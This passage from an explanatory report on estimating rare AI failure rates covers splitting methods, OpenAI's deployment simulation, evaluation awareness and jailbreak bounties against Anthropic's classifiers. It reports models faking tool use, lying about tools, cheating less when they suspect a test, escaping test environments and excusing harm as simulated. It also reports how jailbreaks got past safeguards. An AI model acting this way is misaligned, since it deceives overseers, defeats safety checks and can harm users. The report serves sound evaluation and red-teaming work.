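All these savings depend on the alternative source producing the same failures as the original. Schwarzer and Niekum object that building such a source usually requires knowledge that evaluators lack. Kim and colleagues left out some combinations of model and problem because they found too few failures to work with. Importance sampling is therefore much better at measuring a known kind of failure than at discovering a new one. The methods that use an altered model also need access to the model's internals or output probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models often don't have.

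### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might consist of four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous step has occurred. Evaluators can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample and multiply the results.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to models they could access only through prompts and replies. One failure they studied was a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies, all at least 878 tokens. They then made small changes to these prompts to generate 900 new samples whose replies also exceeded 878 tokens.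 The longest 100 replies in this set exceeded 1,719 tokens, and the longest 100 in the next set exceeded 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. Each of the three selections kept a tenth of the samples, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with as many runs would have produced about one such reply.

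Splitting needs a measure of how close each reply came to failing. Length works for runaway replies, but when a reply either reveals a secret or does not, there may be no intermediate levels to measure. The estimates also apply only to the chosen source of prompts, here artificially generated strings of 40 tokens. When Eshra and colleagues changed the source, the estimated rate of runaway replies from one Nvidia model fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They present their figures as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates for real use. Such methods are still needed with more realistic prompts, because even OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests models on realistic conversations, loses precision when events are rare enough. Splitting agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues could compare the two, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer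 events.

### Which errors matter most

Methods for estimating rare events err in different ways, so choosing between them requires a decision about which errors are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a formula for this. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

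The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when a method estimates zero, which would make some standard measures infinite. The exponent α sets the balance between penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate is penalized nearly five times as much as the high one.

The tests compared several methods on small language models, for events with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. An earlier study had established these probabilities by running the models on more than 4 billion random inputs. Importance sampling over inputs often found no failures and returned zero. A version of splitting that works on a model's internal activity gave estimates centred near the truth but widely scattered. An older method by Wu and Hilton tended to overestimate.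 With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting scored best for two of the three models and tied for the third. With α = 2, the older method scored best. When the estimate will inform a decision about releasing a model, an evaluator may reasonably prefer a method that usually overestimates to one that is more accurate on average, because an underestimate can lead to harm.

### Re-estimating after a recurrence

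After a recurrence, someone who holds this view keeps the method and updates the estimate. The failing queries are especially useful data because they come from a part of the tail that the evaluation set may not have reached. Evaluators can measure each query's elicitation probability by running it on the model many times.

Suppose the evaluators had fitted the line with slope −6, which implies 1.2 failures per million uses, and the assistant then fails five times in its first million. Under that line, 90% of failures should come from queries whose individual chance of failure is between 1 in 37,000 and about 1 in 14. If the five failing queries are in that range, the tail has roughly the expected shape but carries more risk than estimated, and the evaluators can refit the line with the new data. If all five queries fail about half the time, the evaluators should not refit, because the line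 implies that fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 should come from queries that risky. Their test probably missed a group of such queries, and they should estimate separately how often queries from that group occur and how often they cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues suggest doing this continuously. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far in deployment and use it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. Each batch of real queries would extend the data further into the tail, so the forecasts would require less extrapolation.

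Evaluators who respond to every recurrence by re-estimating could do so indefinitely without questioning their method. They can guard against this by stating before release how often they expect to be wrong. In the misuse tests, the straight-line forecast for the riskiest query was too low 34% of the time, so one underestimate is unremarkable. If later forecasts had the same error rate and were independent, three underestimates in a row would occur about 4% of the time, and five in a row less than 1%. A run that long would be a reason to doubt the method.

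## Third view: the tests did not resemble real use

According to the third view, the rating of one failure per million was accurate for the evaluators' tests but not for deployment. Better statistics on the same tests would not have helped, because the failures came from conditions that the tests left out. Statisticians call this mismatch "distribution shift."

A short calculation shows how much one omitted condition can matter. The overall failure rate is a weighted average: each condition of use has a share w of all uses and a failure rate p, and

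overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 uses of the hypothetical assistant are short conversations, in which it fails once per million. The remaining use is a long session with access to the user's files, in which it fails 1 time in 100. The overall rate is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 failures per million uses. Ten of those 11 come from a condition that makes up a thousandth of the use. If the evaluation set contains only short conversations, the evaluators will keep arriving at one per million no matter how many they add. A rare group that a small test misses by chance is a milder problem, because a larger test from the same source will eventually include it.

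### Inputs, environment and recognition

The shares in the formula change when inputs in real use differ from those in the test. Users may send requests that the test writers seldom thought of, or send the same kinds of request in different proportions. Evaluators who know the real shares can use them instead of the test's shares, but only for conditions they tested.

A model's failure rate changes with its environment, even when the request is identical. Many tests examine a single reply, while an agent may call tools hundreds of times in one run and receive results that no evaluator chose. If each call carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, about 3 in 10,000 runs of 300 calls would fail. Tests of a single agent also give little information about how agents behave when many of them exchange messages. Anthropic has acknowledged this type of gap in its own testing. Before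 its models broke into outside systems from misconfigured test environments, it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This is harder to correct than the other two, because any query the evaluators add is also part of a test.

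### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI's deployment simulation is meant to reduce all three differences. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in detail. The team takes recent conversations between users and a model already in use, removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model, with fixed instructions, checks each reply for a list of unwanted behaviours. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate in deployment. After release, the team applies the same checks to real replies and compares the resulting rates with the forecasts.

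The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, eleven of which involved harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

The team made its forecasts for the two middle models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered its forecasts, the scoring rule and the period for measuring outcomes on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not have fitted the revised forecasts to the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

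OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. It describes the errors in the tail as roughly ten times larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often "calculator hacking" occurs, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

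The table compares some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts with what happened. All figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Earlier rate, with GPT-5.2 | Forecast from challenging prompts | Forecast from simulation | Actual rate, with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
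| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI usually tests for harmful content with challenging prompts, which are real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Each prompt is realistic, but the set is not representative of real use. To turn the test scores into rates, the team fitted a line relating scores to real rates for three earlier models. A developer who saw only the test scores might have thought the problem of non-violent wrongdoing was solved. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of these prompts that drew an unsafe answer fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

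Across three releases, the rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where both methods had made a prediction. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. The simulation also predicted the GPT-5.4 rates more accurately for 6 of 9 behaviours.

The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that each behaviour would remain as common as it had been with the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast, and the results did not support it. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. OpenAI puts more weight on the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was better for 8 of 11. But nobody knows in advance which behaviours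 those will be, and a forecast of no change is necessarily wrong by at least that factor for all of them.

### Simulation error and changed inputs

A forecast from old conversations can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users have started asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two by measuring three rates for each behaviour:

- GPT-5.4's rate in real use
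- its rate when they simulated it on conversations from its own deployment
- its rate when they simulated it on older conversations, from GPT-5.2's deployment

All three rates involve the same model. The first two also share the same mix of requests, so any gap between them comes from the simulation. The last two share the same simulation, so any gap between them comes from the change in requests. In an invented example with rates of 30, 10 and 8 per 100,000, the simulation would account for a factor of 3 and the changed requests for a factor of 1.25, so the total error would be a factor of 3.75. The two errors can also be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

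For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the software that serves users, and has since corrected this. The imperfect simulation caused much more error than differences in the prompts, which critics of a test often examine first. Users' requests had changed little in the few months between models. Williams and colleagues warn that requests might change more when a model's new abilities lead people to use it in new ways.

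Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it did between that model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its standing instructions to the models during those months. A rate measured in one week may therefore not hold in another, so evaluators who publish a rate should state the period it covers.

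Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, networks and other systems that change. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that evaluators want to forecast. The team instead used another model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. This model had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to pick the real session out of pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is about what guessing would produce. However, the original session is less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, and new failures are likely to occur in those cases.

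Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, the predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence about any one behaviour, but the conversations were with models several generations older, and anyone can repeat the method for other companies' models.

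### Failures that the simulation cannot find

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The sample from each of the three earlier models contained about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour that rare would appear once per sample on average. By the rule of three, finding no instance in 200,000 replies rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000, so a simulation of this size could not confirm the assistant's rating of one per million.

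The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. But this was the only new kind the team knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so catching it is little evidence that the search would find rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind. Even if the search catches everything that occurs at least ten times, as the team assumed, that result excludes only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

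The method would miss other failures however large the sample. The conversations exclude business customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, and anyone who attached a file. The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses harm that builds up as the user and the new model react to each other, although the team's early experiments with several turns did not improve the forecasts. Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on abilities only the new model has, or attacks on it that people have yet to devise. The checks for dishonesty rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss deception if the model left its intentions out of that text.

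### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a fresh copy of the model each finished conversation and asked whether the conversation came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it.

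| Source of the conversations | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could hardly tell the simulation from real use, but it identified the conventional tests almost perfectly. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or doing school assignments.

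The first column measures a model's ability to spot a test when asked, but a model with that ability may not use it while working. Newer models often do. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

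To judge how far off that test's results are, evaluators need to know how suspicion affected the model's failure rate, as well as that it occurred 96% of the time. If the model never misbehaved while it suspected a test, and never suspected one in real use, the test would show only 4% of the true failure rate, an underestimate by a factor of 25. If suspicion halved the failure rate, the test would underestimate the true rate by a factor of about 1.9. If suspicion made no difference, the test would be accurate, and if it doubled the failure rate, the test would overstate the true rate almost twofold.

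In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had investigators examine the model's internal activity during automated audits, and judged that awareness of being tested shaped some concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the report hardly estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

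Experiments that measure the effect disagree about its size and even its direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real work, so these tests exaggerated the failures. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, and a false purpose had the opposite effect to the correct one. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

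A smaller experiment found a strong effect in the more familiar direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that offered a chance to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line barely affected the preceding version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If it holds more widely, evaluators cannot assume that a correction they worked out for one model will suit its successor.

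### Distribution shift as an excuse

Critics of the third view object that it can explain away any failure. Real use always differs from a test in some respect, so a developer can always point to a difference afterwards and maintain that the original estimate was sound. This defense is weak if the published estimate referred to real use, because an estimate that was right only for the tests was then wrong. It is stronger if the evaluators stated the conditions the estimate covered and the failures occurred outside them.

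Whether a shift explains the failures depends largely on what the evaluators named and measured beforehand. Suppose they had warned that they had not tested long sessions with file access, that such sessions make up about 1 use in 1,000, and that the failure rate there could be as high as 1 in 100. If the assistant then fails five times, all in such sessions, the warning was informative. The chance that all five failures would occur in these sessions is about 62% under the evaluators' figures, but it would be one in a quadrillion if the sessions were no riskier than other uses.

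The same pattern is much weaker evidence if investigators find it by searching after the failures. They can describe a session by its length, language, time of day, tools and hundreds of other features. If 1,000 features are each present in half of all sessions, five unrelated failures would share about 31 of them by chance. An investigator could present any of these as the condition that the tests missed.

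Williams and colleagues named several possible shifts, including new applications, newly connected tools, world events and seasonal changes in use. They measured the combined effect of changed requests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using a comparison that could have produced evidence against their method. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, but they could not attribute the error to users' new habits because their measurements indicated that the simulation was mainly responsible. They did not measure the effect of a major new ability. If a later forecast fails after OpenAI adds one, the new ability will be a plausible explanation given their warning, but someone will still have to test it.

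Developers can also dismiss a failure in a test by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it thought the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to still treat such behaviour as important evidence. In their experiments, Claude Mythos 5 often justified harmful actions by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people affected were simulated. It also frequently took such actions in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

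After a recurrence, evaluators can test the explanation by replaying the failing case many times under the original test conditions. If it fails about as often there as in real use, the tests missed the failure because the evaluation set lacked that kind of request, not because of the environment, and the evaluators need to find out how often users make such requests. If the case fails only once they restore the real tools or the full length of the session, the tests missed it because of the environment. If it stops failing when they add signs of a test, the model was probably responding to those signs, and clean results from other tests with similar signs are also doubtful.

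## Fourth view: a failure that people are trying to cause has no fixed probability

Replaying a failing case is less informative when somebody caused the failure on purpose. That person may have tried thousands of inputs before one worked, and rerunning that input does not show how hard it was to find. The fourth view, common among security researchers, is that evaluators should not assign such a failure a fixed rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on defences against jailbreaks, starts from the premise that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually develop new methods against defences that used to work.

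The calculations for heavy use assumed that failures are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Attackers choose their inputs, learn from refusals and tell one another what works, so neither assumption holds. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten attempts a day to get a forbidden answer from the hypothetical assistant, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance. They should succeed about once in 100 days. Then one of them succeeds and publishes the method. If it works half the time, they will succeed about 5,000 times the next day, all because of a single discovery. A Poisson test would overwhelmingly reject the rating of one per million, but a new estimate of one in two would also be wrong as soon as the developer blocked the method.

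### Average attempts and first successes

A test on fixed prompts estimates how often an average attempt works. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model also needs to know how much effort a determined person would need to succeed once. Suppose the model resists all 100 attack methods in an evaluation set, and an attacker then invents another that always works. The average success rate over the 101 methods is about 1%, but the attacker will use only the new method and succeed every time.

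Attacks that adapt to the model's replies do better than fixed ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises hardly ever worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that revised their attempts step by step. A later version of the study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added a third model and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

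The number of old methods that still work can therefore fall steeply without showing how long a new one would take to find. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that of the jailbreaks the security firm 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The newer models clearly resist known methods better. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because 0DIN had to stop testing when Anthropic suspended access to the model.

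### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published both kinds of measurement for one defence, its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these screening programs on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most of the requests it should refuse.

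Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in the research paper of the same name that the test used kinds of attack that the team had kept out of the classifiers' training.

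The test used thousands of prompts, so the sampling error is only about half a percentage point, but the 4.4% rate applies only to those prompts. Someone drawing from them at random would have an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer in about 16 attempts. That is far from a universal jailbreak, and no single type of disguise got answers to all ten of the test's questions.

To find out what determined people could do, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, submitting 113 reports over two months. Nine reports contained answers to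 more than six questions, and none contained answers to all ten.

Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though they relied partly on participants' own reports, which may be too high. The bounty also tested a prototype that differed from the system in the automated test. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell, and its clean record might not hold for a more practical version.

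One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count it against the classifiers. That was reasonable for a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have had the answers. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing the surrounding software too.

Anthropic then opened a public challenge from February 3 to February 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic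 left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in deployment it could have blocked methods as it noticed them.

Cunningham and colleagues followed four later systems through further bounties. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning methods that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
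|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Replies checked together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Production system, using the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The rates fall, but the counts are small, so the evidence that the production system is harder to break than the first is suggestive at best. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

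Four of the 13 methods used against the first system got answers to all eight questions, as did one of the two used against the second. Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for the third, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so who is attacking can matter as much as how many hours they spend. About 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak for the production system.

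Automation has since shortened the time it takes to find a strong attack. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, Anthropic ran bounties on three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons. It later compared the best human entry on each of eight questions with the results of an automated attack system. In an October update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that the automated system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons and better in 23. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. The update doesn't include a count of universal jailbreaks, so the classifiers may still have stopped most of what they were meant to stop. But the effort people needed in the bounties was already a poor guide to how much a well-equipped attacker would need. Anthropic acknowledges in the roadmap that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future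 attackers.

### Expert hours and the case of Fable 5

The UK's AISI tested safeguards from several developers and found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Its testers needed more time than before for some models and some kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. That matches the roughly 40-fold increase reported in UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

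A test that recorded only whether AISI found a jailbreak would have given the same result both times and missed the large increase in the hours needed. Seven hours is still less than one working day for an expert. The increase was uneven. Davies reported about 5 hours for requests related to biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

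These hours are not comparable with the thousands in Anthropic's bounties, because AISI's figures give the time specialists took to succeed, whereas the bounty figures add up the time of everyone who tried, including newcomers who may have had little chance. Anthropic acknowledges in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that specialists from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found weaknesses in several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, both before and after deployment.

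The number of jailbreaks also depends on what counts as one. Government agencies, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic, none found a universal jailbreak. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated this kind of result as simply a failure of the restriction.

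Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as minor. Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, shown how to exploit one, but Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. The company said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. Both accounts can be true, since people got past the safeguards within days, but thousands of hours of testing had not produced a method that defeated them broadly.

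Anthropic has an obvious interest in the narrower definition, but the wider one has problems too, because some reported jailbreaks may not be jailbreaks. According to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of another researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A count of jailbreaks is hard to interpret unless somebody has checked each report and recorded how many forbidden requests the method works on.

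### Treating effort as survival data

Statisticians reply that probability can still describe deliberate failures. Even if attempts to cause them have no fixed success rate, evaluators can measure and model how success grows with effort.

When an attack repeats one procedure with random variation, its success rate often grows regularly with the number of attempts. If each attempt at request i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the share of requests for which all n attempts fail is the average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Attempts succeed on the easy requests first and on the hard ones much later, so the curve flattens gradually. Suppose many of the probabilities are tiny and spread over several powers of ten, so that each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests for which every attempt fails. If that share is 40% after 100 attempts, it will be 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. Angell and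 colleagues saw a large rise even without an attacker, by sampling more answers to each request. The tail forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on a similar regularity. Each curve holds for only one procedure, however, and someone who invents a better procedure starts a new curve.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, can handle the time until the first break. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of a first break in the next hour if there has been none so far. If the hazard has a constant value λ, the probability that a safeguard survives t hours of attack is

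S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the natural estimate of λ is the number of breaks divided by all the hours that people worked. The hours of testers who never succeeded have to be included. The average discovery time for the four universal jailbreaks of the first system in the table was 27 hours, but that average covers only the testers who succeeded. Somebody who gave up after 200 hours would leave it unchanged, even though those 200 hours are evidence that the system is hard to break.

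The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If that is roughly the hazard, the earlier bounty of 4,720 hours had a 28% chance of ending without one. The success in February therefore does not mean that the bounty was badly run or that the system had become weaker. At the same hazard, the production system had a 63% chance of going 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, so the fact that it did is almost no evidence that it was more robust than the system in the challenge.

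These figures assume a constant hazard, and the challenge gives some reason to doubt it. If four people were equally likely to finish at any time in the seven days, the chance that all four would finish in the last two is (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. Participants were presumably learning as they went. But the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have drawn more effort towards the end. Anthropic did not publish the hours worked each day, but if 60% of the work took place in the last two days, the chance rises to 13%.

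The difference matters when evaluators extrapolate. The table shows two safeguards that each have a 10% chance of falling within 1,000 hours.

| Hours of attack | Chance of a break, constant hazard | Chance of a break, hazard rising in proportion to time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 41% | 93% |

A test of 1,000 hours without a jailbreak could not distinguish between them. Evaluators can learn more by recording when each tester started, how long they worked, what experience and tools they had, and when they succeeded or gave up. They can then estimate separate hazards for experts and newcomers. Without those records, a total such as 4,720 hours is hard to interpret. It averages about 26 hours for each of 183 people, but the person who found the universal jailbreak of the second system in the table took 100 hours. A large bounty might include very few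 people who work that long.

Survival models work well in medicine because the next patients usually resemble the last ones. Future attacks on an AI system are less likely to resemble past ones, because attackers acquire better tools and developers change the safeguards. Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had cut by about 85% the cases in which Fable 5 hands a biology question to a weaker model. Hours spent attacking the earlier, stricter version are only indirect evidence about the looser one. The statisticians are right that effort is measurable, but their estimates describe particular attackers using particular tools on one version of a system.

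### Counting methods instead of incidents

After a jailbreak recurs, evaluators should first find out whether the attackers used the same method. If they did, the new successes provide almost no new evidence about how hard it was to find. They do show that the method still works and that people know about it, so the developer may need to act urgently.

A failure found by a different method is new evidence about how much effort it takes to cause one. Suppose the assistant's evaluators had estimated a hazard of 1 per 3,700 hours, and a second team finds an unrelated universal jailbreak after 200 more hours. At the estimated hazard, the chance of finding one that early is about 5%, so the safeguard is probably weaker than the evaluators thought, or the second team is better. If the second team had worked for 5,000 hours, the discovery would not be surprising.

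Both kinds of recurrence are compatible with a low failure rate among ordinary users, who are not trying to get forbidden answers. Even if hundreds of people are jailbreaking the assistant, an evaluator could reasonably believe that it gives such answers to fewer than one in a million ordinary queries. But a single successful jailbreak is enough to disprove a claim that no working method exists.

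Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. A method that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining it, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero. A method's score can rise after someone publishes it, even if the model has not changed.

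Evaluators who accept the fourth view would replace the rating of one per million with a claim about effort, for example that five experts with specified tools have less than a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. If another team finds one in 40 hours, either the estimate was too optimistic, or the team was unusually lucky, more skilled or better equipped. Evaluators can investigate by giving that team's tools to new teams with similar experience, without telling them the successful method, and timing how long they take to break the original version of the safeguard.

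## Fifth view: the reasoning behind the number was probably wrong

On the fifth view, a recurrence most likely means that the hypothetical assistant's evaluators made a mistake in reasoning from 3,000 clean trials to a rating of one per million. They may have relied on a false premise, used an unsuitable model or made an arithmetic error, and their rating doesn't account for any of these possibilities.

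### How doubt about an argument sets the probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors have worked out how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound. Readers want to know how likely it is overall. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

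P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a reader sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the doubt about the argument. If the authors had calculated one in a trillion instead, the reader's answer would still be one in a million. And if the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

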